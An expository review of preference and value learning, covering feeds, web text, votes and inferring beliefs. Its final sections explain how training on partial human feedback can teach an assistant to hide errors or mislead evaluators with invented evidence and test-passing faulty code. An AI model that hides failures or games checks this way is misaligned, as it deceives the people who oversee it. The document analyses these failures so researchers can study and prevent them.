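The model leaves out habits that build up over time, and it treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. Many economists would object to the second assumption because they trust what people do more than what people say. People may describe themselves as they would like to be, or give the answer they think a researcher wants.

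### Asking Twitter users about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of evidence directly in an experiment with 806 American Twitter users, recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

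Overall, participants rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological list, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological list's political tweets. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). Twitter's randomized experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based algorithm. Time spent and stated preferences therefore agree weakly for tweets in general but conflict for political tweets.

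People choose whom to follow, so someone might see angry tweets simply because they follow angry people. Comparing the ranked list with a chronological one helps account for this, since both would then contain angry tweets. The control is imperfect because people tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so the ranking algorithm has also shaped the chronological list over time. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated about twenty tweets one by one, which is unlike ordinary scrolling.

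Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the algorithm's feed, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so people might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if the pool had contained more of them.

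Reflection can have the opposite effect when groups differ by race or religion. *The Inversion Problem* describes a study of Facebook's news feed in the United States and India, which found that the algorithm ranked posts from friends of another race or religion lower, even though users said they valued those posts just as much. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate, whereas other group biases may be more automatic. A learner therefore can't assume that stated preferences are always more tolerant than clicks.

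A more recent study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared people's feeds with their general values. It surveyed 715 American users of X about basic values such as tradition, caring and security, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The values in posts from followed accounts tended to match the user's own, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The values the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

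Different kinds of engagement gave different pictures of the same people:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to a post because they disagree with it. Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded reactions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other reaction had the weight of a like, replies would account for about two thirds of the total weight. Epstein and colleagues propose that Democrats reply to posts they disagree with and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They haven't tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual reactions came from only 149 people.

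In these results, replies on X match people's stated values less well than likes do, even though replying takes more effort. Someone may deliberately post an angry reply without wanting more posts of the same kind. This complicates the suggestion in *The Inversion Problem* to compare quick reactions such as clicks with more deliberate ones such as comments, on the theory that the deliberate ones are closer to what people want.

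### Inferring value from return visits

Deciding to open an app the next day may involve more thought than watching one more video. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, therefore propose inferring what people value from when they come back. In their model, every session temporarily raises the rate at which the user visits. The rate at time *t* is

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\left( m_{t'}\,\delta_1 e^{-\delta_1 (t-t')} + u_{t'}\,\delta_2 e^{-\delta_2 (t-t')} \right)$$

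where *μ* is the user's basic rate of visits and the sum runs over past sessions at times *t′*. Each session gives an impulsive boost of size *m* and a boost of size *u* that reflects how useful the session was. Both sizes depend on how well the content of the session matched the user's impulsive and reflective tastes. The boosts fade at rates *δ*₁ and *δ*₂.

The central assumption is that the impulsive boost fades faster. In Agarwal and colleagues' simulations, which used decay rates of 4 and 1, the impulsive boost falls to 2% of its initial strength after one unit of time, while the useful boost is still at 37%. Quick returns reflect both boosts, and later returns mostly reflect usefulness. The learner can estimate the two sets of tastes separately by comparing what people saw before quick returns with what they saw before late ones. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the learner could recover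 both from unlimited data if the boosts fade at different rates and some further conditions hold.

In simulations, the estimates improved as the data grew. They were very poor when the two rates were equal, because the learner could not tell the boosts apart. Ranking items by a mixture of both tastes, as an engagement-based system might, gave users about half the achievable utility even when the tastes conflicted only mildly. The model generated all the data, so these results show that the method works if the model is right.

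The data can show that one boost to return visits lasts longer than another, but not that the longer one comes from usefulness. A compulsive habit can also bring people back for years, and Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of their model. They cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention tend to go together, and argue that return visits should at least be a better guide to usefulness than clicks. But a useful service may give people less reason to return, as when a chatbot fixes a problem on the first attempt.

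The proof also requires that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before. This condition is harder to meet on a real platform, since a feed that changes in response to a user's visits violates it. For example, if the platform shows its best material to people who have started visiting less often, good content will appear to precede long absences.

A developer who accepts the model must still be careful about what to optimize. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could raise its daily users by giving people enough impulsive boosts to keep them coming back. Return visits might help a learner estimate usefulness, but a platform that only maximized them could recreate the original problem.

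### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

A thumbs-up is more explicit than a click, but it still records a reaction in the moment. OpenAI had found its users' ratings useful before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update added a reward signal based on these ratings. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. A signal that does little harm as one of several inputs can therefore become harmful when its relative influence grows.

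The tests before launch missed some of the same things as the training. OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model can do well on all of these. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway.

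OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and announces a plan to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The plan resembles the case for return visits and has the same weakness if OpenAI measures satisfaction by continued use, because people may also keep returning to a chatbot that flatters them. In its later account, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch when testers raise concerns, even if the A/B tests look good, which adds a check that doesn't depend on users' reactions.

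## What web text leaves out

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer doesn't show why the user liked it, while text often gives the reason. If someone walked to a café, found it closed and complained online, a value learner that read the complaint wouldn't conclude that the person was fond of walks. But text also has gaps, because writers choose what to mention and whom to address. The same person would probably write nothing on a day when the café was open.

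### Unusual events and obvious norms

Writers tend to mention the unusual and omit the obvious, a pattern known as reporting bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) note in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that the phrase "people murder" is more common than "people breathe", because readers already know that people breathe.

How often something appears in text depends on how often it happens and how likely people are to write about it. Suppose people keep 99 of every 100 promises, and write about one in a thousand of those they keep and one in ten of those they break. About half the promises they write about would then be broken ones. A learner that treated the text as a sample of behavior might infer that people don't much mind breaking promises. Reweighting, as with clicks, would require the probability that people write about each kind of event, which can't be determined from the text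 alone. A learner that took the meaning of the text into account would do better, since many of the posts about broken promises would be complaints.

Kamath and colleagues measured the bias in image captions by searching for keywords and checking samples by hand. In LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, they estimate that only 0.1% of captions described where one thing was relative to another, while 3.2% contained the word "black". People write "a cat and a dog" and don't add which is on the left unless it matters. On tests of position, counting, negation and time order, open-source models trained on such captions scored 54 points below people on average, and training larger models on more captions of the same kind seemed unlikely to close the gap. Changing the instructions to caption writers helped more. For the same images, some instructions produced two to three times as many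 mentions of numbers and positions as others.

*The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared the colors that text gives to objects with the colors people report. On most measures, the text was less accurate for objects with a single typical color, where the color is most obvious. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that very large text-only models overcame some of this reporting bias. Kamath and colleagues suggest that color is easier than a relation like "before" because it looks similar from one object to another. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same color, but "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam".

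The same bias can distort what models learn about norms. For *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues had 555 Americans rate everyday behaviors in various situations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They also asked four language models to predict the average ratings. People rated kissing at the movies 4.6 on average, while the models predicted between 6.1 and 7.5. The researchers suggest that books and films often show romance in cinemas but rarely show how it annoys people sitting nearby.

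### Votes on posts and comments

Many preference datasets use readers' votes as well as the text itself, but votes depend partly on visibility. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) looked at articles on Hacker News, a technology news site, that entered the ranking with exactly three up-votes within half an hour of submission. Among these articles, starting position depended on the scores and ages of competing articles. Those that started on the front page received 57 more up-votes on average than those that started further down.

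Votes also depend on earlier votes. A comment with a high score may attract up-votes because of its score or because it is good, and ordinary records can't separate the two effects. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, separated them with an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 comments an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. MIT News reports that a comment with an added up-vote was 32% more likely to get an up-vote from the next person who saw it, and that its final rating was 25% higher on average. An added down-vote attracted more down-votes, but the extra up-votes from readers who seemed to be correcting it outweighed them. The up-vote effect appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT, fun or general news.

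The share of up-votes changed within groups of users, so at least part of the effect of the added votes came from changed opinions. The added votes might also have attracted different voters, but *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports little evidence of this.

The first votes on real comments come from whoever reads new comments first, so their effects don't average out over a large dataset as the effects of random votes mostly would. If those early readers like jokes, later readers will appear to like jokes more than they would have on their own.

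The effect may differ between sites. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) found that on Reddit posts, a random down-vote lowered the final score as well. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) points out that Reddit ranks items by score, whereas the site in the earlier experiment ranked them only by time. A vote on Reddit can therefore change both what readers think of a post and how many people see it.

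### Using timing to correct for visibility

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains about 385,000 comparisons between comments from 18 Reddit communities, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. To account for differences in visibility, it includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. If a comment from noon has 60 points and one from nine in the morning has 40, the dataset records a preference for the noon comment, which won despite having less time to collect votes. If the scores were reversed, the dataset would leave the pair out, because the earlier comment might have won through its head start.

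This rule doesn't require an estimate of how large the head start is, which is useful because early comments benefit from more than extra time to collect votes. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024), a study of online mental health support, found that the earliest comments got more up-votes despite their lower quality. Their lead was larger than in a simulation where voters arrived at a steady rate and chose at random among the comments already there.

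The rule assumes that posting early is an advantage. *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) found that later comments tended to score higher in four Reddit communities, including r/science and r/news. None of the four is in the Stanford dataset, but if any of its 18 communities shows the same pattern, the rule favors comments there that already had an advantage from being posted later.

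The rule also does not remove the influence of earlier votes. A later comment that happens to get a few quick up-votes can overtake an equally good earlier one, and the dataset will record a preference for the later comment. According to the dataset's documentation, people might have voted differently if they had not seen the scores.

The preferred comment is the later one in essentially every pair, so any wording that reveals that a comment came later will predict the label. Suppose 10% of later comments refer to the other answers, compared with 1% of earlier ones, and readers don't care either way. Only the later comment does so in 0.10 × 0.99 = 9.9% of pairs, and only the earlier one in 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.9%. When just one comment refers to other answers, it is therefore the preferred one 11 times out of 12, and the Bradley-Terry equation gives it 2.4 more reward. Comparing only comments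 posted close together in time would reduce this error, since their wording would reveal less about which came first.

Each comment in the dataset must also have at least one net up-vote, so the data show how readers rank acceptable answers but not which answers they reject.

### Who writes and who stays silent

Readers rarely vote. In the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, readers viewed the comments more than 10 million times and rated them 308,515 times, or about three ratings per hundred views (UPI, 2013). According to the Stanford documentation, Reddit's users are also disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, and a model trained on votes about cooking will predict votes about cars poorly.

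People also adapt to their audience. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, studied whether Reddit users keep quiet when they think most others disagree. They asked 58 members of political communities how likely they would be to post their opinions on topics such as abortion and military spending. Participants said they were likely to post in 47.2% of cases where they thought the majority agreed with them, and in 27.9% where they thought it didn't. They were also less willing to up-vote comments expressing views they thought were unpopular, so votes don't make up for the missing posts.

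On r/politics, Zhao and colleagues found that 74.4% of the shared links had a liberal slant, although only 58.6% of active members called themselves liberal. Self-silencing could explain much of this gap. If liberals posted at the majority rate above and everyone else at the minority rate, liberals would write about 71% of the posts. This estimate is rough because the survey asked about imaginary comments in several communities, while the 74.4% is a share of links posted on r/politics.

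### Reasons and circumstances in text

Despite these gaps, text contains much that action logs lack. A bank record might show that someone didn't pay for a brother's graduate school. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe decisions like this in detail, and thousands of strangers say whether they approve and why. *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds* (2025) hypothesizes that novels, biographies and social media contain enough explanations of behavior for language models to learn to produce good ones. A learner might also infer people's actions from books and video.

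Strimling and colleagues' results support this more optimistic view. GPT-4.5's average predictions were closer to the average American ratings than any of the 555 participants' own ratings, and three other models beat at least 96% of participants. The comparison favors the models, because they were predicting the average while the participants were giving their own views. Still, GPT-4.5's predictions accounted for 89% of the variation between scenarios, which would be impossible if web text left out most of the information about American norms.

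The models' remaining errors tended to go in the same direction, and some don't look like reporting bias. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.7, while people rated it at 6.4. The researchers suggest that the model took "reading" to mean reading a novel, while people thought of hymns and prayers.

Text can even contain moral content that human judges miss. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) examined selected posts where models had detected much more moral content than human annotators had, and an independent expert agreed with the models in most cases.

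### Norms in other societies

Models do much worse at predicting how norms differ between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviors in 10 situations each. The models' estimates varied only 43–49% as much between societies as the survey averages did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting of a behavior, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33.

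The models did best on behaviors that people consider vulgar, such as kissing and flirting, and badly on ordinary ones such as talking. Across the 15 behaviors, accuracy correlated with perceived vulgarity at 0.88. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgar behavior. Reporting bias would produce this pattern, since few people write about how acceptable it is to talk on a bus in their country.

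Part of the error must come from how the researchers asked the question, though. Asking in the local language removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in variation, so the models had some information that English prompts didn't bring out. But the extra variation matched the real differences better in only two of the four models.

The web's unrepresentative mix of writers may affect the models' accuracy less than it seems to. The models were more accurate for richer, more developed societies, which produce much of the web's text, but most of this advantage disappeared after the researchers accounted for two features of the survey results, including how unusual each society's norms were. When the prompt named no society, the models' answers were closest to the ones they gave for the United States and similar countries.

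### Errors with other causes

Some errors are hard to attribute to gaps in the text. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models with commenters on 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, rewritten to disguise the source. The models agreed with the commenters when nearly all the commenters agreed with each other. But when commenters were evenly split, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the commenters' share by about 34 percentage points, because the models usually repeated one verdict. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned in their reasons, compared with 35.2% for the commenters' top ten. Web text must contain this disagreement, since the comments come from a forum that models train on extensively. The narrowing more likely happens later, when developers train models to give good answers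 or when users prompt them. Telling the models which values people tend to raise on each topic improved their agreement with the commenters by 64.3%.

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) asked people and Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to read about a doctor who reports a colleague for fraud and to rate the doctor's possible motives. Gemma rated self-interest and malice lower than people did, and concern for others higher. To find out why, Wu and Shi trained probes, simple tools that estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents a motive. They put the probes' readings and the model's ratings on the same scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright.

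For malice and self-interest, the internal reading and the rating were both low and did not differ reliably, so the model did not seem to understate bad motives in its answers. For duty, the internal reading was 0.69 when the doctor reported the fraud within the clinic, but the rating was 1.18. The model therefore exaggerated good motives when it answered, which missing text doesn't readily explain. Reporting bias would be an odd cause of the weak representation of malice, since people write so much about betrayal and revenge, though the weakness could in principle come from text. The model could also recognize malice when the story gave a reason for it. In a related story, it mentioned a wish to harm colleagues in at most 1% of its explanations, compared with 55–93% after the researchers added a grudge.

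Other errors could have several causes. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat with an AI companion for a month, then compared the values a model inferred from the chats with the participants' answers to a standard questionnaire. The two agreed moderately, but the model overestimated how much people valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Participants complained that it inferred too much from what they happened to mention. That problem comes from what the chats left out, but the model may also have favored some values in general. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models judge violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people do, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. Liberal-leaning web text could produce this pattern, and so could later training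 by developers.

Sometimes the error is in the survey. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes evidence that models' survey answers change with the wording of the prompt. People's answers can change with wording too. In a pilot for *LKValues* (2026), which studied values in Sri Lanka, many people rated "political freedom" as not very important but supported it more strongly when the question described a concrete situation. The researchers think the term was unfamiliar. A learner that correctly inferred support for political freedom from these people's writing would look wrong if it were checked only against the first question.

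## When the learner knows more than the people it learns from

A learner often knows more than the people it observes, although one with only a court file may know less than the judge did. A learner can look up a café's opening hours, read the trials of a drug or check every line of a program, while the people in its records acted without doing so. If it assumes they knew what it knows, it will mistake their ignorance for a preference.

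The closed café in the essay by Steinhardt and Evans is a simple case. Suppose the learner sees someone walk to a café after closing time, and starts out thinking it equally likely that the person wants coffee or wants a walk. Someone who wants a walk goes that way with probability 0.5. Someone who wants coffee goes with probability 0.9 if they don't know that the café has closed, and 0.05 if they do. If the learner assumes that the person knew, then

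$$P(\text{coffee} \mid \text{went}) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.5} \approx 9\%$$

If the learner instead allows an 80% chance that the person didn't know, a coffee seeker goes with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73, and

$$P(\text{coffee} \mid \text{went}) = \frac{0.73}{0.73 + 0.5} \approx 59\%$$

The learner's conclusion therefore depends on its guess about what the person knew. If the chance that the person didn't know is above about 53%, coffee is the more likely motive. Seeing the walk also raises the learner's estimate of that chance from 80% to 91%.

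The next evening is more informative, because by then the person has seen the closed door. Assuming their wishes are the same, the probability that they want coffee falls to 13% if they walk there again and rises to 74% if they don't. A learner that assumed they had known the door was closed all along would put the second probability at only 16%.

Ignorance isn't always this easy to model. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. The person may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about their preferences. They also describe someone who keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them. A learner that watches the keyboard might infer that the person likes resetting passwords. Modeling the person as uncertain about the world wouldn't easily fix this,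 because people forget some strings of characters and remember others.

### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

A learner can treat beliefs as another unknown and infer them along with preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for simulated people looking for a place to eat on a small map. Their learner considers many possible people, who differ in how much they value each restaurant (*U*), what they believe about which ones are open (*b*), how strongly they discount the future (*k*), whether they foresee their own temptations (*Y*), and how reliably they choose the best option (*α*). It then updates on all of these at once:

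$$P(U, b, k, Y, \alpha \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid U, b, k, Y, \alpha)\; P(U, b, k, Y, \alpha)$$

The discounting is hyperbolic, so a reward that arrives after a delay *d* counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. With *k* = 1 and delays in days, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, they switch to preferring the $100.

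In one scene, a diner takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café but passes a donut shop on the way and eats at the donut shop instead. Someone who simply preferred donuts would probably have gone to another branch of the same shop, which was closer to the start. The route makes more sense for someone who set out for the café without foreseeing the temptation, a kind of person Evans and colleagues call naive.

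A simplified calculation shows how much a learner can infer from this route. Suppose a donut is worth 6, the donut shop is three steps away and the café is five. At the start, the donut counts for 6/4 = 1.5, so the diner heads for the café only if it is worth more than 9. At the door of the donut shop, the donut counts for 6 and the café is two steps away, so the diner gives in only if the café is worth less than 18. If the diner is naive and makes no random errors, the café must therefore be worth between 1.5 and 3 times as much as the donut. A learner that looked only at where the diner ate would conclude that the donut is worth more.

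In a second scene, a diner takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop, perhaps because they foresaw the temptation. But if the route also leads towards a noodle shop that has closed, the diner may have wanted noodles and settled for the café after finding the shop shut. The learner therefore can't estimate how much the diner likes noodles without also estimating what the diner believed about the shop. The route suggests a strong liking for noodles if the diner was confident that the shop was open, but is no evidence either way if the diner knew it was closed.

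### Comparing the learner with human judges

Evans and colleagues checked whether people draw similar conclusions. They showed 120 people one of the two scenes, after two earlier trips in which the diner had gone to the vegetarian café. The participants, who knew that the diner had accurate information, rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation of the first scene and avoiding temptation as the most plausible explanation of the second.

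In another experiment, the judges had no such background and wrote their own explanations. There were 31 for the first scene and 40 for the second. They often mentioned mistaken beliefs, such as not knowing about the nearer donut shop or that the noodle shop had closed. The learner and the judges agreed on the three most likely types of explanation for each scene. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation, because temptation explains these routes only if the restaurants' values fall within a narrow range.

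In the last experiment, 50 people saw a diner choose donuts twice and the vegetarian café once, taking the long way round to reach the café. The learner gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the café overall, and 27 of the 50 people (54%) agreed. These percentages measure different things, and 27 to 23 is close to an even split. Still, if people had assumed that the diner preferred the more frequent choice, nearly all would have said donuts.

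Agreement with human judges doesn't show that the learner is right. The diners were fictional, so they had no real preferences to recover, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than human judgment. The learner also had to choose among explanations the researchers had given it, and even so, the data often supported several. More trips would rule some of them out, but behavior can't in general separate what people believe from what they want without further assumptions.

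### Mistaken beliefs about how actions work

People can know the facts of a situation and still be wrong about what their actions will do. Suppose someone wants a room at 20 degrees and sets the thermostat to 30, thinking the room will warm up faster. A learner that knows how thermostats work may infer that the person wants the room at 30 degrees.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for inferring such mistakes. It uses a form of noisily rational choice for sequences of actions:

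$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here *Q* is how good the person thinks action *a* is in situation *s*. It depends on *T*, which gives the situations *s′* that might follow, and on the reward *R* for getting there. *V* is the value of continuing from the new situation, and *γ* discounts the future. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning sets *T* to how the world really works and solves for *R*. Reddy and colleagues instead watch people do tasks with known goals, so they can fill in *R* and solve for *T*, the person's own idea of how the world works. They then use that *T* to infer people's goals in new tasks.

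One known task with a single target isn't enough to infer what a person believes about the controls, because a learner can explain any action by supposing that the person thought it led straight to the target. Several tasks with different targets rule this out, because the same belief has to explain the person's actions in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that people confuse one action with another, so that someone who presses the left button expects what the right button does. This helped when the person's beliefs were fairly close to the truth.

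The experiments on inferring goals used only simulated users moving around a grid. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of users with badly mistaken beliefs, while the new method recovered them accurately. Learning beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than the new method. Most of the benefit therefore depends on tasks where the learner already knows what people want.

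A study tested whether the inferred beliefs were useful. Its 12 participants played the game Lunar Lander, firing thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a task with a known goal. The learner adjusted seven settings of the game's physics, including engine power and game speed, until it found a slower version of the game in which the players' actions would have made more sense. The players seemed to underestimate gravity, and they crashed often.

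The researchers then used this version to help the players. When a player pressed a button, the software inferred where the player expected the craft to go and fired whichever thrusters would take it there in the real game. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less often. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

These results suggest that the software learned something useful about the players, but it may not have learned their beliefs. Someone who knew exactly how fast the game ran but reacted slowly might play in much the same way. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people might instead know the real rules but plan with simpler ones because the real ones are too hard to calculate with. Nobody could check the inferred beliefs directly because the players' actual beliefs were unknown.

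### Judging work that people see only in part

The same problem affects the training of AI systems on human judgments. In an early experiment, people evaluated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it seemed to be holding the ball, and the evaluators approved. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, treats this approval as a judgment of what the robot did, although it would be more accurate to treat it as a judgment of what the evaluators believed the robot had done.

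Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the consequences. An AI system does something, *s*, and a person sees only part of it, *o*. The person forms a belief *B*(*s* | *o*) about what happened. If *G*(*s*) is how much the person would value *s* if they knew about it, their feedback reflects the average of *G* under this belief. The chance that they prefer one partial view to another is then

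$$P(o \text{ over } o') = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\beta\,[\bar G(o) - \bar G(o')]\big)}, \qquad \bar G(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

A developer who applies the Bradley-Terry equation to these preferences, as if the evaluators had seen everything, will recover the average Ḡ instead of *G*. Training then favors whatever looks best to the evaluators.

In the paper's main example, an assistant installs two pieces of software on a user's computer, and the user sees only a log. The first installation succeeds and is worth 1. The second adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can run the second installation in a way that hides any error message. The user dislikes hidden failures even more than visible ones, so suppose a hidden failure subtracts another 5. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the user can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never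 tried to install it. Suppose the user thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure.

| What happened | True value | What the log shows about the second program | Value to the user who reads the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second installation succeeded | 11 | Success | 11 |
| It failed and the error was visible | −4 | Error | −4 |
| It failed and the error was hidden | −9 | Nothing | −1 |
| The assistant didn't try | 1 | Nothing | −1 |

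A hidden failure is the worst outcome, but it looks better than a visible one. If the installation succeeds half the time, an assistant that shows its errors is worth 3.5 on average and appears to be. An assistant that hides them is worth only 1 but appears to be worth 5, so training selects it. Hiding errors stops looking better once the user's suspicion exceeds 5/(5 + *r*), where *r* is the extra penalty. In this case, that threshold is 50%. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated assistants, the behavior changed exactly where this formula predicted.

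A more suspicious user can cause a different problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 20% of the time, so the assistant should not attempt it. If the user thinks there is a 60% chance that silence means a hidden failure, doing nothing appears to be worth −5 when it is actually worth 1. Trying the installation with full error messages is worth −1, and the user values it correctly. Training therefore selects an assistant that attempts a bad installation to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

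Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation, where the system looks better than the best system would and people overestimate its results more. The second is overjustification, where the system gets worse results than the best system would, in ways that make people underestimate it less. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

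They also proved that when each course of events always produces the same log, these are the only two ways for training to go wrong in this model. A system's apparent value equals its true value, plus the average amount by which people overestimate it, minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. So if training selects a system that is worse than the best one, people must overestimate that system more than the best one or underestimate it less.

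The problem would disappear if evaluators knew exactly how the system tends to behave and reasoned perfectly about it. A user who knew that the assistant always tries the second installation would recognize that silence meant a hidden failure. Real evaluators rarely know this, and training keeps changing the system's behavior.

People can also misjudge work they can freely inspect if they lack time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 people had three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a long passage, and 10 students had ten minutes to check a program. After the models were trained on human preferences or an imitation of human checks, people approved their work more often (by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points for questions and 14.3 for programs), but its accuracy barely improved. In one version of the question task, people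 approved 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

These models were small, with 7 billion parameters. For programming, the training signal came from software that ran only the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate people's habit of writing a few easy tests. A more thorough check would have let fewer faulty programs pass.

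### Allowing for the evaluators' beliefs

If the learner knew what the evaluators believed, it could try to work back from their feedback to their values. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes works and sometimes can't. Even with unlimited feedback and exact knowledge of the beliefs, the learner can't distinguish the true values *G* from any others of the form

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c$$

where *c* is a constant and *G′* is a change in values that averages to zero under the evaluators' beliefs for every log they might see. (*G′* must also be something that a reward function could produce.) Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity.

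For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant turned off error messages. Suppose the user considers both cases equally likely and values each at 10. Someone who valued success with hidden messages at 30 and ordinary success at −10 would have the same average, 10, and give the same feedback. A learner that inferred the second set of values would turn off error messages, even though its model of the user's beliefs was correct.

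Lang and colleagues used simulated evaluators to compare a standard learner with one that was given the evaluators' beliefs. They used the example above and another in which a successful installation leaves no message by default. There, the assistant can produce a long log to prove that the installation succeeded, but the user would rather not see it.

| Example | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Standard learner | Learner that knows the beliefs |
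|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures can be hidden | 50% | 50% chance of a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| Failures can be hidden | 10% | 90% chance of a hidden failure | Tries anyway, with errors visible | Doesn't try (best) |
| Success is silent | 50% | 90% chance of success | Doesn't try | Installs quietly (best) |
| Success is silent | 50% | 10% chance of success | Installs with a long log | Installs quietly (best) |

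Knowing the beliefs led to the best behavior in three of the four cases. The theory predicts this result for the example with silent successes, because no ambiguity remains there. Ambiguity does remain in the example with hidden failures, and Lang and colleagues attribute the one success there to luck.

In practice the learner would know people's beliefs only roughly. When there is no ambiguity, small errors about beliefs cause only small errors about values. If *ρ* is the size of the error in the assumed beliefs, and is small enough, then

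$$\|\tilde G - G\| \le \rho\,\|G\|\,Q$$

where *Q* depends on the evaluators' true beliefs. Halving *ρ* halves this upper limit. But *Q* can be very large when the beliefs come close to leaving some value undetermined, so the guarantee may be weak.

### Beliefs about features

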